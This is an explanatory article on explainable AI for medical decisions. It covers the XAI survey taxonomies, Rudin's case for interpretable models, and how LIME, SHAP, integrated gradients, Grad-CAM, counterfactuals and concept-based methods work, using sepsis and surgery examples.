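# Explainable AI for High-Stakes Medical Decisions: Methods, Evidence and the Case for Interpretable Models

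## What explainable AI is and how the surveys of 2018 and 2019 classified it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. In medicine, for example, a hospital's software might estimate that a 67-year-old man recovering from bowel surgery has a 38% risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in the next twelve hours. The screen shows no reason for the estimate. The doctor on call finds a normal temperature and a slightly fast pulse. The estimate might be due to a slow drift in the blood tests that nobody on the ward has noticed, or to a white cell count that someone typed into the wrong field. The doctor would order blood cultures and perhaps antibiotics in the first case and correct the record in the second, but can't tell from the number alone which case it is.

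### Models, black boxes and explanations

The software contains a model, which is a rule learned from past cases that turns facts about a patient into a prediction. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, write a model as a function *b* that takes a record *x* with a fixed number of facts (such as age, pulse and white cell count) and returns a predicted outcome, *b*(*x*). A learning algorithm, rather than a programmer, produces this function. It receives the training data *D*, which here would be the records and outcomes of some thousands of earlier patients, and finds a function whose predictions fit those outcomes well.

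The simplest measure of a model is its accuracy, the share of patients for whom its prediction turns out right. If the model gives a percentage, its accuracy depends on the threshold someone picks, such as an alarm at 30% and above. Medical papers therefore often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. If 10 of 100 patients develop sepsis, there are 900 possible pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without. A model that gives the higher risk to the patient with sepsis in 765 of those pairs has an AUC of 0.85. Chance would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Because the AUC measures only ranking, a model that reported half of every patient's true risk would have the same AUC as one that reported the true risks, but it would mislead any doctor who took its percentages literally.

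A black-box model is one whose workings people cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes two kinds: models too complicated for anyone to comprehend, and models whose owners keep them secret. ResNet, a popular network for classifying images, is an example of the first kind. It has about 50 million learned numbers and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations on a single picture, according to Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*. A secret model may be simple. For example, a company could make an eight-question scoring sheet a black box by refusing to publish the points. Publishing the points would let people follow the scoring sheet, but publishing ResNet's learned numbers would do very little to help a doctor understand how it works.

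An interpretable model is one whose designers have restricted its form so that people can follow how it reaches its predictions. Guidotti and colleagues found that the literature recognised a small set of these: decision trees, if-then rules, and linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. A rule for sepsis might raise the alarm if the pulse is above 110 and the blood pressure is low. Even these models can be hard to follow if they are large, and a tree with four thousand branches is no easier to follow than many black boxes. Researchers therefore usually judge how easy a model is to follow by its size, measured by the depth of a tree, the number of conditions in a rule or the number of non-zero weights. Guidotti and colleagues consider size only a rough approximation to how well people understand a model.

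A post hoc explanation accounts for a model's output using a separate method, applied after training. It is local if it covers one prediction (why the model gives this man a 38% risk) and global if it covers the whole model (what generally raises the predicted risk). Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021) point out in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* that anyone who understands the whole model can explain a single prediction, and that an analyst can work towards a global picture by collecting local explanations, patient by patient and then group by group.

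### Four problems under one name

Work on explanation began long before the recent interest in it. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, trace the idea to 1958, when the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed AI systems that would operate on statements in a formal language, which people could read and correct. Expert systems followed, but lost popularity in the 1990s because so much expert knowledge is unspoken and hard to write down. Neural networks, which pass their inputs through layers of simple arithmetic units with learned weights, were far more powerful but far harder to follow. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, set up a programme on explainable AI, and a European data protection law with clauses on automated decisions took effect in May 2018. Papers on the subject multiplied, and Guidotti and colleagues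 found that each research community had its own meaning of "explanation" and that nobody had organised the results.

Their solution was to sort methods by the problem that each one solves. They arrived at four problems, which the sepsis model can illustrate.

Explaining the model means finding a simple stand-in for the whole of it, called a surrogate model. In their notation, *f*(*b*, *D*) = *c*, where a method *f* takes the black box *b* and a dataset *D* and returns a comprehensible predictor *c* that imitates *b* on patients in general. For example, an analyst could run the sepsis model on 20,000 old records and train a small decision tree to reproduce its outputs. The tree would be fitted to those outputs, not to what actually happened to the patients. Its branches would then serve as a global explanation.

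Explaining one outcome is a more modest task. Here *c* only has to imitate *b* in a way that accounts for a single record *x*, and a further function turns *b*, *c* and *x* into an explanation *e* that a person can read. This explanation need not hold for any other patient. For the man of 67, *e* might be a short rule, or a list showing how much each of his blood results raised or lowered the prediction. Such lists are called feature attributions, and LIME and Shapley values are two well-known ways of computing them.

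Inspecting the black box yields a picture or a text *v*, so that *f*(*b*, *D*) = *v*. One common picture shows how the average predicted risk changes as an analyst varies the pulse from 60 to 140 and holds the other inputs fixed. Because *v* makes no predictions, an analyst cannot check it against the black box's predictions, as one can with a surrogate.

Designing a transparent model does not involve *b*. A learning algorithm *L* takes the training data *D* and returns a predictor *c* that people can follow, *L*(*D*) = *c*. The predictor can again be a decision tree, but this time the tree learns from what happened to the patients, and the hospital uses it to make the predictions. The same software can build both kinds of tree, depending on which column of the spreadsheet the analyst tells it to predict.

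Guidotti and colleagues left two questions aside because they found too little written about them. The first is whether the person seeking an explanation can query the black box at will or only study a fixed set of its past decisions. The second is whether that person knows all the inputs. A hospital that has bought a secret model would have to answer both before trying any of the methods above. The survey also considers the time a user has for an explanation important, since someone in an emergency needs a simpler explanation than someone approving a loan. None of the works it reviewed had measured how long people took to understand their explanations.

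### Accuracy and fidelity

A surrogate model has two easily confused scores: accuracy, which compares its predictions with what happened to the patients, and fidelity, which compares them with the black box's predictions. Guidotti and colleagues compute both with the same formula and change only the reference values.

If a black box correctly predicts whether a patient has sepsis for 85 of 100 patients, and a surrogate agrees with it on 90, the surrogate's accuracy depends on the ten patients on whom they disagree. Because there are only two possible answers, the surrogate is right about each of those patients if the black box was wrong, and wrong if the black box was right. If *w* of the ten disagreements fall on the black box's mistakes, the surrogate gains *w* correct answers and loses 10 − *w*, so it is right on 85 + *w* − (10 − *w*) = 75 + 2*w* patients. That is 75 patients if all ten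 disagreements fall on patients the black box got right, and 95 if all ten fall among its 15 mistakes.

So a surrogate that is right on 95 patients and one that is right on 75 may be equally good imitations of the same black box. A surrogate's high accuracy is no evidence that it describes the black box, and it is not always desirable. A surrogate with perfect fidelity would be right on exactly 85 patients and would copy all 15 of the black box's mistakes, which is what an investigator looking for the causes of those mistakes would want. If a surrogate were right on 95, the hospital would have good reason to replace the black box with it.

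Fidelity measures only whether the two models' outputs match. Running them side by side will reveal the ten patients on whom they disagree, but not whether they agree on the other 90 for the same reasons. Suppose the black box relies on blood pressure, while the surrogate relies on whether the patient is receiving noradrenaline, a drug used to raise blood pressure. The two might match on nearly every patient, yet the surrogate's rule would name an input that the black box never used. More generally, Rudin notes that a near-perfect imitation can rest on entirely different inputs. Such a surrogate lacks faithfulness, which requires an explanation to reflect what the model actually used and computed, beyond matching its outputs.

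### What the other surveys added

Gilpin and colleagues, whose survey concentrates on neural networks, judge an explanation by its interpretability, meaning how well a person can understand it, and its completeness, meaning how accurately it describes the system. An explanation is more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. One can always explain a neural network completely by printing every parameter and operation, but a doctor on call could not use that explanation. Gilpin and colleagues conclude that researchers should assess a method along the whole range from simple to complete explanations and let users ask for more detail.

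Gilpin and colleagues also warn that people asked to rate explanations tend to prefer simple ones, so a developer who relies on such ratings may produce explanations that are persuasive but not informative. A doctor's approval of an explanation is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is good. Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to offer a simplified description to increase trust if its users cannot understand its limitations.

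Gilpin and colleagues classify methods by what they explain about a network. Some explain processing, or how a particular input leads to a particular output. Others explain representation, or what information the network holds in its layers and units. The third category covers networks that produce explanations themselves, and it does not fit neatly into the four problems of Guidotti and colleagues. It includes networks trained on human-written examples to add a "because" sentence to each answer. A reader can understand that sentence, but the calculation that produced it and the answer may be as opaque as before. In one system that Gilpin and colleagues describe, the network generates the explanation only after it has made its decision.

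In the same year, Adadi and Berrada (2018) published *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, a broader and less technical survey meant to introduce researchers and practitioners to the field. According to Schwalbe and Finzel, it covers 381 papers on methods, ways of measuring explanations, and the psychology of the people who receive them.

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reviewed about 400 works and made the audience part of the definition of explainability. An explanation gives details or reasons that make a model's functioning clear, and what is clear to a statistician may not be clear to a surgeon or a patient. Even a linear model, which they count as transparent, may need charts and other post hoc help when the audience is not expert. The most common aim in the works they reviewed was to extract information about the relations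 inside a model. Only a small share aimed for trust, which many people regard as the main purpose of the field.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues divide methods into transparent models and post hoc explanations, then grade the transparent models. A model meets the lowest grade if people can analyse mathematically how it gets from input to output. It meets the next, decomposability, if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense on its own. It meets the highest if a person can work through the whole model in their head or on paper. Each grade includes the requirements of the ones below it. A rule list meets the highest grade with five rules but not with five hundred. The grading is a useful refinement of the earlier classification because interpretability is a matter of degree even among models of a single type.

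Tjoa and Guan (2019) surveyed explainable AI for medicine in *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. They mainly distinguish explanations that people can grasp at a glance, such as a sentence or a heat map over a scan (a saliency map), from explanations that lie in a mathematical structure and require training to read. Neither kind is satisfactory for a clinic. A heat map is easy to look at, but when it highlights the wrong region, it often doesn't show how to correct the model. The mathematical methods may carry more information, but few clinicians could use it. Tjoa and Guan then apply the same categories to published work on diseases of the brain, breast, lung, skin and heart, and advise clinicians to approach the methods with caution. They argue that medicine has to consider risk and responsibility in a way that many other fields do not, and that leaving decisions to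 machines that cannot explain them would be shirking that responsibility.

Perhaps Tjoa and Guan's most useful finding is that most of the methods they reviewed had not been tested on people. Many researchers simply assumed that their explanations were easy to interpret. Tjoa and Guan suggest a better test, in which people attempt a hard task that they get right 40% of the time without help. Different groups then receive explanations from two systems. If one group rises to 50% and the other to 80%, the second group's explanations are better. They cite a roughly similar experiment, in which online workers used heat maps to identify objects in photographs. The workers were right 61% of the time with a newer kind of heat map and 44% with an older kind. They were members of the public looking at everyday objects, so the result is weak evidence of how radiologists would do with scans.

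### An objection, and later revisions

The surveys disagree on what "interpretable" and "explainable" mean. Tjoa and Guan use the two words interchangeably. Gilpin and colleagues hold that explainability requires more than interpretability. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat interpretability as a property a model has by design, and explainability as something a method can add.

Rudin describes a "chasm" between explaining a black-box model and building an interpretable one, and complains that research on explanation had obscured it. People were building a second model to explain the first when they could have made the first one understandable. To her knowledge, every recent review also implied that interpretable models are generally less accurate. Her complaint is partly fair. Guidotti and colleagues do give transparent design its own category, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues put the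 same distinction at the top of their scheme. But Guidotti and colleagues also list transparent design as one of four ways to "open the black box", although a transparent model is not a black box. They ask how much accuracy people are willing to lose for interpretability, which assumes that some loss is inevitable. Their classification also treats the four problems as parallel, whereas Rudin thinks that explaining a black box is the wrong problem to work on for high-stakes decisions.

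Later surveys kept the distinction and rearranged much of the rest. Several members of the group behind the survey of four problems revised it in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021), which sorts methods by the type of data (tables, images or text) and the type of explanation, such as a rule, a heat map, a typical case or a counterfactual. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the prediction. Someone with a model for chest X-rays can find methods for images more easily than under the older scheme. Bodria and colleagues also compared methods experimentally, checking among other things whether similar cases received similar explanations.

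Their scheme also classifies each method as model-agnostic or model-specific. A model-agnostic method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, while a model-specific one uses its internal structure. If a commercial model's internals are secret, a hospital can use only model-agnostic methods. Carrillo and colleagues note that because these methods work from a sample of inputs and outputs, the explanation can vary with the sample.

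Schwalbe and Finzel reviewed more than 50 surveys and arranged their categories in the order in which someone would build an explanation system. The order starts with the task and the model, moves to the properties of the explanation method, and ends with how to measure its quality. The measures range from calculations that involve no people, through ratings by people, to tests of a person and a system doing the real task together. A hospital would most want to see the last kind, which requires systems in actual use. In *Explainable AI applications in the Medical Domain*, a review of 198 articles on explainable decision support, Prentzas, Kakas and Pattichis (2023) report that medical AI had done well in retrospective studies but very few applications had reached practice.

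There are three main views on which kind of system doctors should have, and these classifications don't settle the question. Some hold that hospitals should use the most accurate models available, even if they are black boxes, and add post hoc explanations for clinicians and patients. Rudin and others want interpretable models to replace black boxes in high-stakes decisions. A third group would judge a model much as drugs are judged, by clinical evidence that it is safe and helps patients, whether or not anyone can follow its calculations.

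## How methods for explaining black-box models work

Most post hoc methods explain a model's prediction by changing part of a patient's data, such as a blood result or a patch of a scan, and measuring how the prediction changes. The methods differ in what they change, what they hold fixed, and how they summarize the results for clinicians, so two sound methods can explain the same prediction differently.

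### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a small surrogate model around one patient. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) reasoned in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near a single case.

To explain the 38% risk of sepsis predicted for the 67-year-old man, LIME makes several thousand altered copies of his record, perhaps with a slightly higher pulse or a slightly lower white cell count, and runs the sepsis model on each copy. It then fits a linear model to these predictions, using no more than, say, five inputs and giving more weight to copies closer to his real record. The doctor sees a bar chart of the linear model's five weights, perhaps with the fast pulse raising the predicted risk and the normal temperature lowering it.

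With *b* for the black box and *c* for the surrogate, LIME looks for the *c* that minimises

*L*(*b*, *c*, π) + Ω(*c*), where *L*(*b*, *c*, π) = Σ π(*z*) [*b*(*z*) − *c*(*z*)]².

The sum runs over the altered copies *z*, so *L* is large if the surrogate's predictions are far from the black box's on copies that resemble the patient. Each copy's weight is π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the real record and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away has 0.02. Ω(*c*) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any surrogate with more than a set number of inputs, which rules those surrogates out.

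The surrogate can use different inputs from the black box. For a scan, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and makes the altered copies by greying out some of the patches. The clinician then sees the patches that most raised the score. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025) lists diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays among LIME's uses. LIME was slow on images when it was new. Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain a prediction from a large image network, compared with under three seconds for a model of 1,000 decision trees.

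Guidotti and colleagues class LIME as a method for explaining one outcome. How well it does this depends heavily on σ. Suppose the sepsis model adds 20 points to the risk once the pulse passes 100 and otherwise ignores the pulse, and the man's pulse is 104. If nearly all the weight falls on copies with a pulse between 101 and 107, the surrogate will give the pulse no importance. If the neighbourhood extends well below 100, the pulse may rank highest on the chart. Both charts describe the model correctly within some distance of the patient, but the doctor can't tell from the chart which distance the analyst chose.

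*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, adds that LIME's results vary with how the software generates the altered copies, and that with poor settings they may reflect noise. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no linear surrogate will be faithful if the model is highly non-linear even close to the patient. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and showing that figure to the user. This would help, but a good fit in a badly chosen neighbourhood would still mislead. The guide also notes that LIME's weights do not add up to the difference between the patient's risk and a baseline risk, so a clinician has no simple way to check whether the list is complete.

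### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members according to what each one contributed, so the shares add up to the total. In a medical model, they divide the prediction among the inputs in the same way.

Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of a complication from oxygen level and age. It predicts 10% with neither input, 30% with only the oxygen level, 20% with only the age, and 60% with both. Together, the two inputs raise the predicted risk by 50 percentage points. Each input's share of that increase depends on which one the model receives first, so the method averages each share over both orders.

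| Order | Points added by oxygen level | Points added by age |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen level, then age | 20 | 30 |
| Age, then oxygen level | 40 | 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

Oxygen gets 30 points and age 20, which sum to the 50-point rise. For *M* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

Here *S* is any set of the other inputs, |*S*| is the number of inputs in it, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only the inputs in *S* are known. The factorials give the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, both shares are one half, as in the table.

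Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same form, a baseline plus one number per input. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy all three of the following conditions. The baseline and the numbers must add up to the prediction, an absent input must get zero, and an input's number must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. They named their version of these values SHAP (Shapley additive explanations).

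Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a prediction for every possible set of inputs, which is over a million sets for 20 inputs. Lundberg and Lee found a shortcut, which is to use LIME with different weights. Their version gives the most weight to copies that keep nearly all of the patient's inputs or nearly none, rather than to copies close to the patient. With ten inputs, a copy that keeps one or nine of them gets 70 times the weight of a copy that keeps five. LIME's usual weights are a matter of judgement and do not generally yield Shapley values.

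SHAP, like LIME, explains one outcome. Its few numbers leave out a lot, mainly how inputs interact. In the example, oxygen level alone adds 20 points, age alone adds 10, and the combination adds another 20. SHAP splits those last 20 points equally between the two inputs, which gives Shapley values of 30 and 20. A different model might predict 40% from the oxygen level alone, 30% from age alone and 60% from both, with no interaction, and have the same Shapley values. A doctor could not tell from the chart whether low oxygen is especially dangerous in older patients.

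### Simulating an unknown input

Most models cannot make a prediction from an incomplete record, so the software has to simulate the missing values. Lundberg and Lee define *v*(*S*) as the average prediction over patients who share the known values. If the only known value is an age of 80, the software should average the model's predictions over the oxygen levels of 80-year-olds. But there may be few or no past patients who share a dozen known values, so most software takes a shortcut and fills in the missing values from randomly chosen patients of any age.

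The shortcut is harmless if the inputs are unrelated, but in medicine they seldom are. For example, monitors in an operating theatre record the heart rate from the electrocardiogram and the pulse rate from a sensor on the finger, and the two are nearly always equal. If the software keeps the heart rate at 120 and fills in the pulse at random, it may run the model on a patient with a pulse of 60. Carrillo and colleagues point out that, in several methods of this kind, correlated inputs lead to artificial records that would hardly ever occur in reality. The training data contained almost no such patients, so the model's predictions for them may be arbitrary, but the software still includes them in the average.

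The definition that Lundberg and Lee started from, which averages over patients who share the known values, avoids impossible patients but can give credit to an input that the model ignores. Suppose a model uses the heart rate and ignores the pulse, and a patient's heart rate raises the predicted risk from 10% to 30%. Random filling correctly gives the heart rate all 20 percentage points and the pulse none. With Lundberg and Lee's definition, either input alone takes the prediction to 30%, because knowing the pulse reveals the heart rate. Each input therefore gets 10 points, even though the model didn't use the pulse.

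Random filling is better for learning which inputs the model uses, provided that its predictions for odd combinations of inputs are sensible, while averaging over similar patients is better for learning which facts about the patient carry information about the prediction. The two charts look the same, so a hospital should ask its supplier which kind it has bought.

### SHAP in the operating theatre

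*Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) describes one of the first medical systems to use Shapley values. The system, Prescience, predicts the risk of hypoxaemia (low blood oxygen, defined in the study as an oxygen saturation of 92% or less) in the next five minutes. Its model adds up the outputs of 1,242 decision trees and takes in 3,905 inputs, so no anaesthetist could follow it during an operation. The data came from 53,126 procedures at two hospitals.

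Prescience shows the current odds of hypoxaemia relative to the typical odds, along with the inputs that contributed most. In one example the odds were 2.4 times the typical level. A high body mass index multiplied them by 1.9, a low tidal volume (the amount of gas in each breath) by 1.4, a normal pulse by 0.75, and everything else by 1.2. The factors multiply because the system computes Shapley values for the logarithm of the odds, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the odds. Percentages would be awkward to add because the total could exceed 100. The practical argument for showing the factors as well as the total is that the anaesthetist cannot change the patient's weight during surgery but can adjust the ventilator.

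Lundberg, Nair and colleagues simulated unknown inputs by filling in values from 20 typical records that summarised the whole dataset. They also treated the moving averages of each signal as one input, which prevented the software from combining, for example, one patient's latest oxygen reading with someone else's average for the past minute. The grouping does not prevent such mismatches between related signals such as heart rate and pulse, which remained separate inputs.

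Five anaesthetists tested Prescience on recordings of past operations. Their AUC for predicting hypoxaemia in the next five minutes was 0.66 without its help and 0.78 with it, while Prescience alone reached 0.81. When they disagreed with its estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The result is encouraging for the predictions but provides little evidence about the explanations, because the anaesthetists received both together and might have done as well with the predictions alone.

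The study also illustrates why a Shapley value should not be read as treatment advice. Prescience's predicted risk rises when the patient is breathing a high concentration of oxygen. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues suspect confounding, presumably because anaesthetists give more oxygen to patients who are already in trouble. An anaesthetist who turned down the oxygen because it was listed among the factors raising the risk could cause the event that the system predicted. The attribution would still be correct, because it describes how the inputs affect the model's prediction, not how a treatment affects the patient.

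Averaging Shapley values over many patients also gives a global ranking of inputs. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues published such rankings, along with curves that plot predicted risk against a single input, which are a way of inspecting a black box. Predictions made before surgery depended surprisingly heavily on which of the two hospitals the patient was in, probably because one was a major trauma centre with sicker patients.

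### Heat maps for images

Shapley values take a lot of computation for images. A 100-by-100-pixel image has 10,000 inputs, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, note that going through them in a single order would take 10,000 runs of the network. Methods for neural networks therefore often use the gradient, which a computer can calculate for all the pixels in one backward pass. The gradient for pixel *i*, written ∂*b*/∂*xᵢ*, is the rate at which the network's score for a diagnosis changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. Colouring each pixel by its gradient produces a saliency map, a technique that *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied to image classifiers.

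A plain gradient can be close to zero even for the evidence that matters most to a prediction. For example, a score might rise from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, then stay level. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, even though setting the input to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0. Likewise, when a network gives a diagnosis a probability near 1, the gradient may be almost zero at the lesion responsible for that prediction.

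Sundararajan and colleagues solve this by starting from a baseline *x*′, usually a black image, and brightening it in small steps until it becomes the real scan *x*. They average the gradient over all the steps and multiply it by the total change in the pixel:

*IGᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ [∂*b*(*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*xᵢ*] d*t*.

They call the results integrated gradients. In the example with one input, the gradient is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2. Its average is ½, and multiplying that by the input's change of 2 gives 1, the full change in the score. For a scan, the integrated gradients of all the pixels add up to the difference between the scan's score and the baseline's. In practice, 20 to 300 steps are enough to come within 5% of this total.

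Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease, from photographs of the back of the eye. The highlighted pixels lay on the visible lesions, with positive values around the edges and negative values inside, which suggested that the network was responding to the lesions' boundaries. An eye specialist could compare the map with the photograph, and Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that specialists might use such maps when deciding borderline grades.

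The choice of baseline matters as much here as the choice of filling does for SHAP. With a black baseline, the formula gives any black pixel a value of zero, whatever its role in the prediction. On a chest X-ray, air appears dark, and a collapsed lung shows up as a dark area where lung tissue should be. A map computed from this baseline would tend to leave out that area.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree even when both are computed correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a score equal to the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients assign the whole score to the input of 1, because it stays the smaller one as both inputs rise proportionally from the baseline. Shapley values assign half to each, because neither input raises the score until the other is present. Mathematical conditions narrow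 the choice of method but do not settle it, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) works with larger regions. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, which scan a picture with layers of small filters. Each filter in the last of these layers yields a feature map, a coarse grid recording where in the picture the filter found its pattern. Grad-CAM first measures how much each feature map *Aₖ* matters for a diagnosis with score *y*, by averaging the gradient over the map's *Z* cells:

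*aₖ* = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*y*/∂*Aₖ*(*i*, *j*).

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

heat map = max(0, Σ *aₖAₖ*).

The software stretches the Grad-CAM map over the scan, and the clinician sees a warm-coloured patch. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis*, researchers have used such maps for tuberculosis detection, among many other tasks. Their advantage over plain gradients is that each map is specific to a diagnosis. Selvaraju and colleagues found that, for a picture containing a cat and a dog, the older methods produced nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog", whereas Grad-CAM highlighted one animal or the other. Pneumonia and an enlarged heart can therefore have different maps on a chest X-ray.

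The resulting heat map has low resolution. The feature maps in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe had 14 by 14 cells. On an X-ray 35 centimetres wide, each cell would cover a square 2.5 centimetres across, larger than many lung nodules. Setting negative totals to zero also removes any region that counted against the diagnosis, so a radiologist sees only the evidence for it.

Heat maps aim to explain a single prediction, but they provide no surrogate model whose predictions an analyst could compare with the network's. They also show which area of an image influenced the network without identifying which feature in that area mattered. A highlighted patch at the top of the right lung could mean that the network responded to a cavity typical of tuberculosis, to the collarbone, or to the contrast between the two. The radiologist has to infer which, and will naturally choose an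 explanation that makes medical sense.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation shows what would have changed the model's answer, rather than dividing credit among the inputs. The software searches for the record most similar to the patient's that gets a different answer from the model. If the sepsis alarm sounds at a predicted risk of 30%, the doctor might read that it would have stayed silent had the patient's pulse been 92 instead of 104. For a scan, a second network redraws the image with the smallest change that reverses the diagnosis, and the clinician compares the two versions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 imaging studies in which clinicians judged explanations. Five of those studies used counterfactuals.

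Closeness has to be defined, because beats per minute and white cells per litre can't be compared directly. One way is to divide each change by how much the input typically varies between patients. If the pulse typically varies by 15 beats, a drop of 12 beats counts as 0.8. If the white cell count typically varies by 5 units, a drop of 2.5 units counts as 0.5. If either drop alone would silence the alarm, the software would report the white cell count, which has the smaller scaled change, and not mention the pulse. A different scale could reverse the choice. The doctor therefore learns one way the prediction could have been different, but not how many other ways there were or how much each input contributed.

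A counterfactual explains a single outcome, and Carrillo and colleagues see its main use in showing people how to overturn an unfavourable decision. This suits a loan applicant, who can pay off a debt and apply again, but it is less suited to a patient, because a drug that slows the heart might stop the sepsis alarm without treating the infection. A doctor can safely use the counterfactual to judge whether the alarm depends on weak evidence, such as a single doubtful reading, but should not use it as a target for treatment.

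### Similar past cases

Doctors often reason from earlier patients, and some methods explain a prediction by retrieving similar past cases. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers before it makes a prediction. Software can store these lists for an archive of images and find the ones closest to a new patient's. A dentist examining a white patch on a tongue might see three earlier photographs that the network represents similarly, along with their biopsy results. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* (2026) found two studies that used reasoning from past cases.

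Influence functions select cases by estimating how the prediction would have changed if a particular patient had been missing from the training data. Doing this exactly for 50,000 patients would mean retraining the model 50,000 times, so the method uses gradients to approximate the change. The most influential case may not look much like the new patient. It could be a mislabelled scan that pushed the model towards a wrong prediction, which would be more useful for the developer to know about than the doctor.

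Both kinds of retrieval explain a single outcome. To show more broadly what the model treats as typical, researchers can also choose a few prototypes, which Bodria and colleagues define as examples that characterise a whole class. Prototype networks build the comparison into the model itself. All these explanations are ambiguous because a picture has many properties. The three earlier patches may resemble the new one in texture, position or the lighting of the photograph, and the doctor has to guess which resemblance mattered.

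### Concept-based explanations

Pixels are poorly suited to explaining medical predictions, so concept-based methods try to use terms that clinicians use instead. The best known, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), measures how sensitive a network's prediction is to a given concept. Bodria and colleagues give the example of how sensitive a prediction of "zebra" is to the presence of stripes.

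An ophthalmologist might want to know whether a network's grade for diabetic retinopathy depends on microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the retina. The analyst collects some photographs that show microaneurysms and some random ones, and runs them all through the network up to a chosen layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups by their values in that layer. The direction *v* from the random group to the microaneurysm group represents the concept. Among the patients whom the network graded as severe, the analyst calculates the share for whom a small step in the direction *v* would raise the score for "severe". A share of 90% suggests that the network generally treats microaneurysms, or something that accompanies them in the example photographs, as evidence of severe disease.

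TCAV gives a global result for a class of patients and produces no surrogate, so it counts as a method for inspecting a black box. It can only test concepts that someone has thought of and collected pictures for. If the network relies on the make of the camera that took the image, a test for microaneurysms will not reveal it.

A concept bottleneck model has the concepts built in. It first predicts findings such as "microaneurysms present" from the image and then predicts the diagnosis from those findings alone. The clinician can see and dispute these findings. This is an attempt at transparent design, but only half of the model is transparent, because the step from image to findings usually remains a black box. Ud Din and colleagues describe a concept-based system for pregnancy ultrasound that researchers tested with 46 clinicians, with prospective trials at six hospitals.

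### Which methods medical studies use

Grad-CAM and SHAP are the dominant explanation methods in current medical research, and the choice between them depends largely on the type of data. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that studies mostly used Grad-CAM for images and SHAP, followed by LIME, for tables of patient data. Studies of text and genetic sequences tended to display attention weights, which show how strongly a network links one part of its input to another. Sundararajan and colleagues caution that attention weights alone are an incomplete explanation, because information also travels through a network by other routes.

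Reviews of single fields show the same division more sharply. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (2026) counted 76 uses of explanation methods, of which 36 were Grad-CAM and six were SHAP. Among the imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 20 used Grad-CAM, nine SHAP and six LIME. In *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* (2026), where most of the data are tabular, 21 of the 22 studies with explanations used SHAP. SHAP also leads in reviews that mix types of data. *Explainable AI in healthcare* (2026) covered 36 studies, some of which used several methods, and counted about 21 with SHAP, 12 with Grad-CAM and 11 with LIME. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), which covered explanations tested on users, 17 studies used SHAP and seven used Grad-CAM.

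Of the 61 studies with explanations in *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (2026), 45 only ranked the inputs by importance. Such a ranking usually describes the whole model, so a doctor can't use it to see why one patient's prediction is high. Nine studies used SHAP and three used counterfactuals.

These counts show how often researchers use each method, not how well it works. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), a study of explanations for heart specialists, attributes the repeated use of the same few methods to popularity, not to any systematic comparison. Convenience is probably another reason, since SHAP and Grad-CAM work on models that researchers have already trained, whereas a concept bottleneck requires a new model and a set of labelled findings.

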